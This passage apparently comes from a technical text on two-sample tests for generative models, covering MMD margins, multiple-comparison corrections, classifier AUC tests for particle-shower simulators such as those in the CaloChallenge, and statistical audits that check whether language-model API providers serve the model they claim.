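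Regulators can sometimes state a tolerable difference between drugs directly. The MMD has no natural unit, and Liu and Gandy list the interpretation of the margin as an open problem. A partial solution is to translate the margin into the amount of a known fault it allows. By the calculation for Newcomb's outliers, a generator that ruins a fraction ε of its images and is otherwise perfect has a squared MMD of at most 2ε², for a kernel with values between 0 and 1. A margin of 0.0142 on the MMD therefore allows 1% of images to be bad in any way. It may also allow a slight fault in every image, which could matter more or less to a user than the 1%.

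Small margins also require a lot of data. Suppose two typical images have a similarity of 0.61, the value for a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth. The formulas for the average sampling error then imply that, at a margin of 0.0142, even a perfect generator would need more than 20,000 images per sample to pass the resampling test. That is more than twice the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set.

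### Many models and repeated checks

Each additional model adds comparisons, and seven generators make 21 pairs. If all seven were equally close to the data, testing each pair for a difference at the 0.05 level would produce about one false difference on average. Dividing the level by 21 keeps the chance of any false difference at or below 5%, but each test then has less power because its p-value must be below about 0.0024.

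Testing only the best model does not avoid the problem, because picking the one with the smallest MMD favours a model that was lucky in this sample. Suppose seven GANs are equally flawed and the test would reject each of them 80% of the time. If the results were independent, the test would reject the selected model only when it would reject all seven, which is 21% of the time. An uncorrected p-value for the selected model is therefore too large, which makes the model look better than it is.

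Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Selecting the Best in GANs Family*, describe the correction for selecting the best model that they and Yamada and colleagues applied to the seven CIFAR-10 GANs. The winner is the GAN with the lowest MMD estimate, so its estimate must be below the runner-up's, and the corrected p-value compares it only with values below that limit. The calculation requires an estimate that is roughly normally distributed even for a perfect generator, and the standard MMD estimate is not. Tsai and colleagues instead average over randomly chosen pairs of images, about five times as many pairs as images, which makes the estimate noisier but nearly normal. The best GAN still failed the test after the correction.

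Picking the largest differences causes the opposite error. Yamada and colleagues generated data with 50 features, of which only 10 differed between the two samples, and kept the 30 features with the largest MMD. Tests on the same data that didn't correct for this selection declared too many unchanged features different, while corrected tests kept the false-alarm rate near 5%. A simpler remedy for both errors is to choose on one part of the data and test on another, as is done for kernels.

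Bińkowski and colleagues, who introduced the Kernel Inception Distance, used the relative test to control a GAN's learning rate, the size of the adjustment to its weights at each training step. Their program regularly tests whether the current generator is closer to the real images than an earlier version was, and lowers the learning rate if several tests in a row fail to show an improvement.

The rule requires several failures in a row because a single test can easily miss a real improvement. If the test has 80% power and the rule requires three failures, an improving generator would trigger it about 0.8% of the time at any given point, assuming the tests are independent. A generator that has stopped improving would trigger it 86% of the time. Uncorrected p-values are acceptable here because a mistake loses some training time and nobody reports the p-values as evidence.

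Repeated checks are not acceptable when a developer keeps training until the generator passes an ordinary two-sample test. If the generator never improves and each check has a 95% chance of rejecting it, the chance that it passes at least one of 20 independent checks is 64%. Dividing the significance level by 20 makes this worse, because a stricter level makes each check easier to pass. With an equivalence test, the same division helps because it limits the chance of ever declaring a poor generator close to the reference data.

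## Particle-shower simulators and very large samples

Particle physicists train generators to imitate Geant4, a program that simulates how particles pass through matter. They can run Geant4 again when they need more reference data, whereas image researchers usually have a fixed stock of real photographs. Physicists often test with hundreds of thousands of samples, enough to reject almost any generator, so they also need to know how large the generator's faults are and whether those faults matter.

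### Why physicists want to replace Geant4

A calorimeter is a dense detector that measures a particle's energy by stopping it. When a photon or electron enters, it produces secondary particles, which produce more in turn. This cascade is called a shower. Geant4 simulates it by following the secondary particles one by one. *CaloClouds II* (Buhmann, Gaede and colleagues, 2023) reports up to 40,000 separate energy deposits from a single photon. *L2LFlows* (Diefenbacher, Eren and colleagues, 2023) reports that Geant4 takes about four seconds to simulate one photon shower on an ordinary processor.

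*CaloChallenge 2022* (Krause, Faucci Giannelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that simulation takes the largest share of computing for the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN in Geneva, and that simulating calorimeters accounts for most of that share. If the number of simulated collisions does not keep pace with the number recorded, the simulations will limit the precision of many measurements. Older shortcuts replace the detailed shower simulation with fitted formulas, which run much faster but usually lack the accuracy that precise measurements need.

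A neural network can instead learn to generate showers from Geant4's examples. Physicists divide the calorimeter into small cells called voxels and record the energy deposited in each one. The network takes the energy of the incoming particle and returns an energy for every voxel.

### Testing the reference against itself

A test needs to know how large its statistic can get when there is no difference. The permutation test answers this by shuffling labels. When the reference is itself a simulator, there is a more direct way, which Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, set out in detail:

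1. Draw two fresh samples from the reference and compute the statistic between them.
2. Repeat this many times. The results show the range of values that a perfect generator would produce.
3. For a test at the 0.05 level, take the value that only 5% of the results exceed as the threshold.
4. Compute the statistic between a reference sample and a generated sample of the same sizes, and reject if it exceeds the threshold.

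The threshold depends only on the reference, the statistic and the sample sizes, so physicists can find it once and use it for every generator. A permutation test, by contrast, has to reshuffle the samples for each new generator.

The drawback is that this procedure needs a lot of reference data. Grossi and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of samples with up to 100,000 points each, which is easy when a mathematical formula generates the points. If each point were a simulated shower, the same procedure with 50,000 points per sample would need a billion showers. At four seconds each, Geant4 would take about 130 years to simulate them on one processor. Physicists therefore usually draw repeatedly from a fixed stock of simulated events. For one data set, Grossi and colleagues had 177,252 simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. They shuffled the jets, split them in half, drew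 a sample from each half, and repeated this 1,000 times. Because the repetitions share jets, the stock limits how reliable the threshold can be.

### The area under the curve

Physicists often report the result of a classifier test as an area under the curve (AUC) instead of an accuracy. The classifier gives each shower a score, which is higher when the shower looks more like a generated one, and labels it as generated if the score is above a chosen cut-off. The curve plots the share of generated showers above the cut-off against the share of Geant4 showers above it, as the cut-off varies.

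The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen generated shower scores higher than a randomly chosen Geant4 shower. Suppose three generated showers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three Geant4 showers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The generated shower has the higher score in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. An AUC of 1 means that the classifier separates the two samples perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

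A better classifier might still tell generated showers from reference showers. The ideal classifier would compute the ratio of the generated and reference probability densities at each shower, and no other classifier can have a higher true AUC. Diefenbacher and colleagues therefore describe a measured AUC as at best a lower bound on the ideal classifier's AUC.

The AUC can also serve as a test statistic. With n held-out showers from each source and no real difference, it has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1/√(6n). For n = 50,000 this standard deviation is 0.0018, so a test at the 0.05 level rejects any generator with an AUC above 0.503. Most of the generators discussed below have AUCs far above 0.503, and physicists use the AUC to measure the size of the difference.

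### The CaloChallenge

The CaloChallenge began in early 2022 as a common benchmark for shower generators. More than 60 participants contributed 31 models, 23 of them completely distinct, including GANs, autoencoders, normalizing flows and diffusion models. The benchmark has four sets of showers, each with a separate evaluation file. The photon showers have 368 voxels, and the pion showers, which are more irregular, have 533. The two electron sets contain the same physics at different resolutions, with 6,480 and 40,500 voxels.

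Krause and colleagues compared the models on quality, generation time and number of parameters. The quality measures included histograms of single physical quantities, kernel and Fréchet distances, and the AUC of classifiers trained to separate each model's showers from Geant4's.

Favaro, Giammanco and Krause (2025), in *Fast, accurate, and precise detector simulation with vision transformers*, compared two kinds of generator on the same four sets. A normalizing flow turns random numbers into a shower with a single reversible transformation, while flow matching takes many small steps, like the Rectified Flow model tested on CIFAR-10. For each generator, one classifier used the raw energy in every voxel, and another used only physics features, such as the centre and width of the shower in each layer. The table gives the AUCs. The flow-matching results for electrons come from CaloDREAM, an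 entry in the challenge.

| Showers | Normalizing flow, raw voxels | Normalizing flow, physics features | Flow matching, raw voxels | Flow matching, physics features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photons, 368 voxels | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Pions, 533 voxels | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Electrons, 6,480 voxels | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Electrons, 40,500 voxels | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

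For pions, the classifiers distinguished generated showers from reference showers better with the raw voxels than with the physics features. The flow-matching showers would look nearly perfect on the physics features alone.

The normalizing flow's electron showers show the opposite pattern, which reveals a weakness in the raw-voxel classifier. The physics features are computed from the voxels, so any difference in the features must also be present in the voxels. An ideal classifier on raw voxels would score at least 0.84 on the finest electron showers, but the trained one reached only 0.64. With 40,500 inputs, it failed to learn a difference that was clear from a few well-chosen summaries.

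Flow matching is more accurate than the normalizing flow but slower. On a graphics processor, it took 23 to 125 milliseconds per shower, compared with 2 to 12 for the normalizing flow. Geant4 takes roughly ten seconds to simulate one of the electron showers on an ordinary processor.

### Scores that depend on the sample size

Buhmann and colleagues compared three models that generate photon showers as clouds of points instead of grids. The original CaloClouds is a diffusion model that takes 100 steps. CaloClouds II needs 25 evaluations of its network, and a compressed version needs one. On a single processor, CaloClouds II runs 6 times as fast as Geant4, and the compressed version runs 46 times as fast.

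Buhmann and colleagues found all three models reasonably close to Geant4 on histograms of six quantities, such as the energy per cell and the position of the shower's centre. They then trained a small network on 25 physics features to tell Geant4 showers from generated ones, using 500,000 Geant4 showers and 500,000 from each generator. The AUC was 0.999 for CaloClouds, 0.928 for CaloClouds II and 0.923 for the compressed version.

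The original model's showers were therefore almost perfectly separable from Geant4's, although the histograms looked similar. Buhmann and colleagues attribute much of the later improvement to how energy spreads out from the shower's axis. They compared this spread with Geant4's using the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance (earth mover's distance), after rescaling each quantity. The distance was 0.039 for CaloClouds, 0.012 for CaloClouds II and 0.008 for the compressed version. Two sets of Geant4 showers were 0.0007 apart, which shows how much of each distance could be sampling noise.

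An AUC of 0.928 is hard to interpret without knowing how many showers were used to train and test the classifier. Diefenbacher and colleagues showed this with L2LFlows, which uses 30 normalizing flows, one for each layer of a calorimeter. Each flow takes into account the energies in the previous five layers. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier on raw voxels with increasing numbers of showers, using 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They averaged the results over ten trainings.

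| Showers from each source | Of which used to train the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 95,000 | 57,000 | 0.852 |
| 190,000 | 114,000 | 0.877 |
| 380,000 | 228,000 | 0.896 |
| 760,000 | 456,000 | 0.940 |

The generator was the same in every row. More held-out showers make the AUC estimate more precise but don't raise it on average, so the increase comes from a better-trained classifier. Diefenbacher and colleagues could not tell whether the AUC would eventually approach 1. L2LFlows scores better than CaloClouds II in some rows and worse in others, but none of these comparisons is fair because the two studies also gave their classifiers different inputs.

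Comparisons at the same sample size are more informative. With 95,000 showers from each source, the older generator BIB-AE had an AUC of 0.995, against 0.852 for L2LFlows. Diefenbacher and colleagues confirmed the ranking by training a classifier to tell the two generators apart, which it did perfectly, and then giving it Geant4 showers. On average it assigned them a 98.8% probability of coming from L2LFlows. This method needs fewer Geant4 showers because the classifier trains only on generated ones, but it can't detect a fault that both generators share.

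### A control for the classifier

A classifier's score can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the generator. For example, if some training showers end up in the held-out set, even a perfect generator could get an AUC above 0.5. Training the same classifier to distinguish two sets of reference data can reveal such errors. Diefenbacher and colleagues did this with Geant4 showers and got an AUC of 0.5.

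Rolph, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shower Shapes and Data-Driven Simulation Studies*, included the control in their experiment. Their reference data were real electron showers recorded in a prototype calorimeter at CERN, rather than Geant4 output. They described each shower by its width, the depth at which it peaks and the shape of its profile along the beam. One generator drew the logarithms of these three quantities from a correlated normal distribution. The other, a copula method, did the same, then adjusted each quantity to match its measured distribution.

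For the control, they split the real showers at random into two halves and trained a classifier to tell them apart. They repeated the whole procedure with ten random splits. The control's AUC was 0.500 ± 0.012. The AUC was 0.573 for the normal distribution and 0.550 for the copula, so both generators differ detectably from the real showers. The normal distribution put too little probability in the tails, which the copula reproduced much better.

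The control also helps readers interpret individual results. Rolph and colleagues trained separate classifiers for each beam energy, and at energies between 0.7 and 0.9 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) the generated showers scored no higher than the control. Without the control, a reader would not know whether a score slightly above 0.5 reflected a fault in the generated showers or noise.

### Simpler statistics

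A classifier takes time to train. In *Refereeing the Referees*, Grossi and colleagues compared five simpler statistics:

- *Sliced Wasserstein distance.* Project all the points onto a line in a random direction, sort both samples, and average the gaps between points of the same rank. Then average over many directions.
- *Mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.* Compute the largest gap between the cumulative curves for each feature separately, and average over the features.
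- *Sliced Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.* Do the same along random directions instead of single features.
- *Fréchet distance.* Compare means and covariances, as FID does, with a correction that extrapolates to an infinite sample.
- *MMD with a polynomial kernel of degree four.* This cannot detect differences beyond the fourth moment.

If a single feature has real points at 0 and 1 and generated points at 2 and 3, pairing them in sorted order gives two gaps of 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 2. Sorting is quick, whereas computing the MMD for two samples of 50,000 involves 2.5 billion cross pairs.

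Grossi and colleagues generated data from known formulas and distorted copies of the data in seven ways. They shifted the means, widened the spread, weakened the correlations between features, raised values to a power slightly above or below one, and added normal or uniform noise. For each test and distortion, they fixed the sample size and searched for the distortion strength at which the average statistic just reached the rejection threshold, so that the test rejects roughly half the time. Lindsay and Liu's credibility index is instead the sample size at which a test rejects a model with a given fault about half the time.

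No test was best for everything. On data made of several clusters, the mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was often about ten times as sensitive as the others, probably because a slight shift of a narrow cluster changes the cumulative curve sharply. But the statistic compares one feature at a time, so it cannot detect weakened correlations, which the Fréchet distance detected best. On data drawn from a single correlated Gaussian, most tests performed about equally well.

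For simulated jets, the sensitivity of the Fréchet distance depended on the units of measurement. It detected weakened correlations only after Grossi and colleagues had shuffled about 22% of each feature's values, but 0.6% was enough when they first rescaled every feature to the same spread. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic gave the same results either way, because stretching an axis does not change the height of a cumulative curve.

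They recommend the quick one-dimensional tests for comparing many models during development. On the jets, the sliced Wasserstein distance usually did as well as the others within the uncertainties, and was up to 50 times faster.

### The New Physics Learning Machine

Physicists first designed the New Physics Learning Machine, a classifier test, to search collision data for signs of unknown particles. It compares recorded events with simulated ones and does not require a description in advance of what an anomaly would look like. The same test can compare a generator's samples with reference data.

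The classifier estimates a function f(x), the logarithm of the ratio between the generated density and the reference density at x. It builds f from a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels centred on thousands of data points. With m generated points and n reference points, the statistic is

t = 2 [ Σ f(y) − (m/n) Σ (e^f(x) − 1) ]

where the first sum runs over generated points y and the second over reference points x. The first term grows when generated points fall where f is positive. The second stops the classifier from inflating f everywhere. If f is zero at every point, so is t.

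Suppose a region holds 10% of the reference data and 11% of 10,000 generated points, and f captures this difference exactly. The second term is then zero, and t is about 10.8. Whether that is large depends on the values of t that a perfect generator would give.

This test computes its statistic, t, on the same points the classifier trained on, unlike the classifier test of Lopez-Paz and Oquab. That uses all the data but lets the classifier fit noise, so t is large even when the two samples come from the same distribution. Testing the reference against itself corrects for this, as long as the classifier is retrained each time. In one four-dimensional example, t would average about 98 for a perfect generator, with a standard deviation of 14, so an excess that added 10.8 would be hard to notice.

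In *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025) added this test to their earlier benchmark. The table shows results for 20-dimensional data in five clusters, with 50,000 points per sample. The middle columns give the smallest detectable distortion at the 0.05 level, so lower is better. The distortions are measured by the maximum shift of each mean, the share of each feature's values shuffled to weaken correlations, and the standard deviation of the added noise.

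| Test | Shifted means | Weakened correlations | Added noise | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.005 | not detectable | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Sliced Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.058 | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| MMD, degree four | 0.044 | 0.017 | 0.44 | 1.4 |
| New Physics Learning Machine | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.037 | 6.2 |

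The New Physics Learning Machine was usually the best or second-best test across the benchmark, and it did not share the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic's blind spot. On three features of simulated jets, it was up to a hundred times as sensitive as its competitors. Its advantage shrank in higher dimensions, where kernel methods lose power.

It was also far from the theoretical limit. The likelihood-ratio test, which is the most powerful test possible when both densities are known exactly, detected shifts of 0.0002, about a twelfth as large.

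The classifier test takes 6.2 seconds per run, so finding its threshold with 10,000 runs of the reference against itself takes about 17 hours, compared with under three minutes for the mean Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Choosing the classifier's settings takes further runs, and the settings affect which faults it detects best. Grossi and colleagues therefore suggest using the classifier test for the final check of a finished generator, and quicker tests while the design is still changing.

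### How many events before the faults show

A physicist who plans to generate a million events needs to know whether the generator's faults will be detectable in a sample that large. Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, used the New Physics Learning Machine to answer this for FlowSim, a fast generator of jets. Each jet has 16 measured properties, such as its momentum and the number of particles it contains. The reference data came from a conventional simulation with a simplified detector model instead of a full Geant4 simulation.

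The tests compared a million reference jets with FlowSim samples of different sizes, and each test was repeated 40 times. The results are reported as Z-scores, which express a p-value as a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Z-score of 1.645, and a p-value of about 0.0000003 corresponds to a Z-score of 5.

| Jets generated by FlowSim | Median Z-score |
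|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 |
| 20,000 | 1.62 |
| 50,000 | 3.82 |
| 100,000 | 7.08 |
| 200,000 | 11.82 |

FlowSim looks perfect when tested with 5,000 jets but fails by a wide margin with 200,000. With 20,000 jets, the median is close to 1.645, so FlowSim's credibility index for this test is about 20,000.

The largest Z-scores are less certain than they look because they rely on a fitted curve. Cappelli and colleagues compared the reference data with itself only 200 times for each sample size, too few to directly measure a p-value below 1/201, or about 0.005. They fitted a chi-squared curve to the results and read the smaller p-values from its tail. The curve fitted well, but they do not yet know why.

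They also swapped the roles, using FlowSim as the reference and testing whether jets from the conventional simulation match it. This is useful when real data are scarce, because the generator can supply the large sample. The Z-scores were slightly lower, 11.15 instead of 11.82 at the largest size. The threshold also has to be found again for each generator.

The classifier can also help locate faults, because it gives every generated event a score. Cappelli and colleagues demonstrated this on two normalizing flows trained on a four-dimensional mixture of bell curves, one with 100,000 examples and the other with 500,000. Tested on 10,000 points each, the flows had median Z-scores of 9.88 and 1.93. The researchers then plotted the 1% of generated points with the highest scores. For the first flow, these points were concentrated in the tails, which it reproduced badly, while for the second they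 were spread more evenly, as expected if most of the high scores were due to chance.

### What error physicists can tolerate

Physicists have no generally agreed AUC or Z-score for accepting a generator. Cappelli and colleagues say acceptance depends on the precision and control each application requires. In practice, physicists combine several kinds of evidence.

Researchers testing particle-shower simulators first remove differences that no detector could measure. Buhmann and colleagues ignored any cell with less than half the energy that a particle typically leaves when it passes straight through, because electronic noise would hide such a signal. They also grouped the generated points into the detector's actual cells before testing. This resembles rounding the pixels of GAN-generated digits to black or white, but here the detector's limits justify it.

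They then check the quantities that an analysis will use. For photons of fixed energy, the average energy L2LFlows deposited in the calorimeter was within 0.75% of Geant4's, and the relative spread was within 5%. BIB-AE's errors reached about 1% for the average and 15% for the spread. The classifier could separate L2LFlows from Geant4 with an AUC of 0.94, so a generator can be easy to tell apart from the reference simulator and still be accurate on the quantities of interest.

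Whether the generator's 0.75% error is small enough depends on the number of showers. If single measurements vary by 5%, the average of 40 showers has a standard error of about 0.8%, which would hide the generator's error. With 1,000 showers, the standard error falls to 0.16%, and the generator's error would be nearly five times as large. A generator that is good enough for a small study may therefore be unsuitable for a precise one, unless physicists correct the error by calibration.

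Physicists could formalize such a decision with the equivalence test from the previous section. Its margin is hard to choose for an MMD, but a physicist can require the average energy to be within 0.5% of Geant4's. Such a test would cover only the quantities physicists choose to compare, which is a reason to run a classifier on the raw voxels as well.

Speed matters too, since it is why physicists want a generator. Krause and colleagues looked for Pareto fronts, sets of models that no other model beats on both quality and speed. BIB-AE and L2LFlows illustrate the trade-off. In the largest batches on a graphics processor, BIB-AE was about 16,000 times as fast as Geant4 on an ordinary processor, and L2LFlows was about 470 times as fast. When generating one shower at a time on an ordinary processor, L2LFlows took nearly 20 seconds per shower, about five times as long as Geant4.

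## Language-model services and a reference model

A shower generator only approximates Geant4, so a large enough sample will reveal the difference, but a language-model service can match its reference exactly. Developers such as Meta publish the weights of some models, and other companies host these open-weight models and charge for each request. The customer sends a prompt and receives text but cannot inspect the model that wrote it. If the company runs the published weights with the agreed settings, its text has the same distribution as text from a copy that the customer runs. The null hypothesis is then exactly true, and a valid test at the 0.05 level rejects it at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size.

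A provider may change a model from its reference version. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, makes the model cheaper to run. A provider may also add a watermark (a statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-made), train the model further, or answer with a smaller model without telling customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question of whether a service matches its reference model as a two-sample problem. Auditors had mostly compared services by their accuracy on short-answer questions, usually using only the model's most probable answers, but many users sample from the full range of answers and want long ones.

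### Kernels for text

The auditor picks a set of prompts and collects completions from both the service and the published weights. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, with completions of up to 50 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so about 10²⁵⁵ different 50-token completions are possible. The test statistic estimates the squared MMD, and the kernel is zero for completions of different prompts, so only completions of the same prompt count as similar.

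They compared three kernels for pairs of completions:

- *One-hot.* The similarity is 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. With enough samples this kernel detects any difference, but small samples of long texts rarely contain two identical ones.
- *All-substrings.* The similarity counts the stretches of text that the two completions share. This kernel also detects any difference eventually, but it is very slow.
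- *Hamming.* The similarity is the number of positions at which the two completions have the same token.

The Hamming kernel can miss real differences because its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the published model answers "red wine" or "white bread" equally often, and the service answers "red bread" or "white wine" equally often. Each word is equally common at its position in both, so the MMD is zero, although the two never give the same answer. In practice the Hamming kernel was still the best of the three. With ten completions per prompt on one set of Wikipedia prompts, it detected watermarked and quantized versions of a model in 79% to 100% of trials. The one-hot kernel detected them in about 5% of trials, no more than the false-alarm rate.

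Gao and colleagues computed p-values either by testing the published model against itself 1,000 times, as physicists do with a simulator, or by shuffling labels, which requires no extra completions. The two methods gave the test similar power.

The table shows how often the Hamming test rejected altered versions of several models at the 0.05 level, with 250 completions each from the altered version and the reference. The reference is the same model at full precision, with 32 bits per weight.

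| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The test's median power across five models and all the alterations was 77.4%. It detected further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It had little power against 16-bit weights, the mildest form of quantization.

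Models from different developers split text into different tokens, so comparing them requires matching single characters instead. This lowered the test's power against 8-bit Llama-3 8B from 79% to 30%, though 50 completions per prompt raised it to 96%. The test still detected a swap to a model from another family every time. Swaps within the Llama family were harder to detect, with power as low as 53%.

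### An audit that accepts two precisions

Many people regard 16-bit weights as a legitimate way to run a model, so a service that uses them should pass. Gao and colleagues therefore used the null hypothesis that the service matches either the 32-bit or the 16-bit model. This null is composite, meaning that more than one distribution satisfies it. The auditor tests the service against each version and rejects the composite null only if both tests reject.

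Requiring both tests to reject needs no correction for running two tests. If the service runs the 16-bit model, the test against that model rejects at most 1% of the time at the 0.01 level, so both tests reject together at most 1% of the time. The requirement lowers power, because a service that differs from both versions is flagged only if both tests detect a difference.

In the summer of 2024, researchers audited 31 endpoints from nine companies, covering four Llama models. An endpoint is one company's service for one model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. For the two smaller models, they added prompts that asked for code and for chat answers. They ran each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the runs rejected the null hypothesis.

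The audit flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four from Amazon Bedrock, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed.

The 20 passes are weaker evidence than the 11 failures. When the researchers ran the same procedure on altered models, it detected 4-bit weights every time, but it detected 8-bit weights in 12% of trials for Llama-3.1 8B and never for Llama-3 8B. A company serving either model with 8-bit weights would very probably have passed.

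### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

A single audit quickly becomes outdated because a provider can change its service at any time. Two later tests are meant to make frequent checks affordable by requiring very little text.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compares a service's log-probabilities on two occasions. Before a model emits a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some services return the logarithms of the largest ones. These contain far more information than the one token drawn. On each occasion, the test sends the letter "x" ten times and asks for one token each time. It averages each token's log-probability over the ten requests, takes the mean absolute difference between the two occasions, and gets a p-value by shuffling the occasion labels.

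A single request is not enough, because the same weights and prompt can give different probabilities each time. Over two weeks, the log-probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned for "x" fluctuated around their averages. Providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic, as does the hardware that handles the request. An auditor who required exact equality would raise an alarm over this noise, so the researchers treat each returned value as a draw from a distribution.

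In one study, researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five models, many with tiny changes, and measured how well each test separated altered models from unaltered ones. The AUC was 0.915 for the log-probability test and 0.670 for the Hamming test. The log-probability test detected a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the log-probability test and $146 with the Hamming test.

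Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Nobody confirmed any of these changes. Two providers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes but said they could not share details. The method also works only if the provider returns log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

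*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement with a test that uses the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. If two tokens compete and the model's raw score for the first is higher by d, the first has probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)) at temperature T. Suppose the scores are tied and a small change to the weights opens a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability moves from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a very large sample to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it moves from 50% to 99.995%, which a few answers are enough to detect.

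The auditor looks for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token. It sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. With up to 2,000 prompts, this search found at least one near-tie on 78% of 131 endpoints. The auditor stores 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later asks for three new answers to each.

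Even if two tokens remain exactly tied, all three answers will agree 25% of the time by chance, so raising an alarm whenever a token goes missing would be useless with one prompt. Averaging over five prompts reduces this noise. In the benchmark of altered models, the test reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, while the best version of the Hamming test cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

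The researchers sampled 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and reported a change only if the answers stayed different for at least four days. Eight endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

### Honest services with different settings

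Most customers want to know whether they are getting the model they paid for. The null hypothesis "this service returns the same text as the published weights" is stricter, because a provider may change the text without changing the weights, for example by adding a system prompt (instructions that precede the customer's request).

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the Hamming test rejects when only a system prompt has been added to a model. It tried three prompts on each of five open-weight models: a single space, a one-line greeting and a longer customer-service instruction. The test rejected in 10 of the 15 cases, including three of the five where the prompt was only a space. These rejections are correct, because the text distribution did change, but an auditor who reported them as model swaps would be falsely accusing the provider.

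One test compares which tools models pick, not their wording. Many models now work as agents that call outside programs, for example to send an email or book a meeting, and some services return only the call. The test gives the model 20 tasks, each with several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and records its choice 50 times per task. The kernel is 1 if two records have the same task and the same choice, and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD is the sum of squared differences between the two samples' tables of frequencies, and shuffling the sample labels within each task gives the p-value.

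The tool-choice test rejected all 630 pairs of different models and none of 36 comparisons of a model with itself. With the added system prompts, it rejected in 1 of 15 cases. Fifteen cases from five models are a small sample, but the difference between 1 and 10 rejections is large. On nine real endpoints, the tool-choice test accepted seven and the Hamming test accepted one. Token counts suggested that five of the nine had hidden system prompts, but nobody outside the providers knows which models were running, so this comparison does not show which test was right.

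In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) audit a service by asking it to choose from short lists of options such as letters, numbers or colours. The audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. It separated 16 models well, but a harmless configuration change could make it reject a service even when the model was the same. The researchers stress that the audit cannot distinguish a substituted model from added tools or other changes to the service.

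One remedy is to tolerate small differences, with a margin like those in an equivalence test. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CertClaim* that this fails for coding agents. They ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. Some legitimate changes moved the agent's behaviour 4.6 to 13.5 standardized units from the default, while three cheap derivatives of the model moved it only 1.7 to 3.1 units. Any margin wide enough to pass every legitimate configuration therefore also passed all three derivatives. The Hamming test rejected every audit in which the provider had only switched off the model's reasoning mode.

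When Lu and colleagues tested honest services against only the default configuration, the average false accusation rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four. The rate rose because the honest services differed from the default, and more data made that difference easier to detect.

Their solution extends the composite null from two precisions to a list of every configuration the provider may use. The auditor compares the service with each configuration in turn, using several kinds of evidence, and rejects only if no single configuration accounts for all of it. The auditor combines the evidence within each configuration because otherwise a substitute model could pass different checks by resembling different configurations. In the same experiment, this null hypothesis kept the rate of false accusations at or below 3.9%. The guarantee covers only listed configurations,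 so an honest provider using an unlisted one could still be falsely accused.

### Substituting only some of the answers

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses the term dilution for a dishonest provider replacing the model on only some requests. Dilution is hard to detect with an MMD for the same reason that Newcomb's two outliers are. When the provider replaces the model on 10% of requests, the squared MMD is a hundredth of its value under full replacement, so the test needs about 100 times as many samples. The tool-choice test detected a substitute that answered 70% of requests but missed one that answered half.

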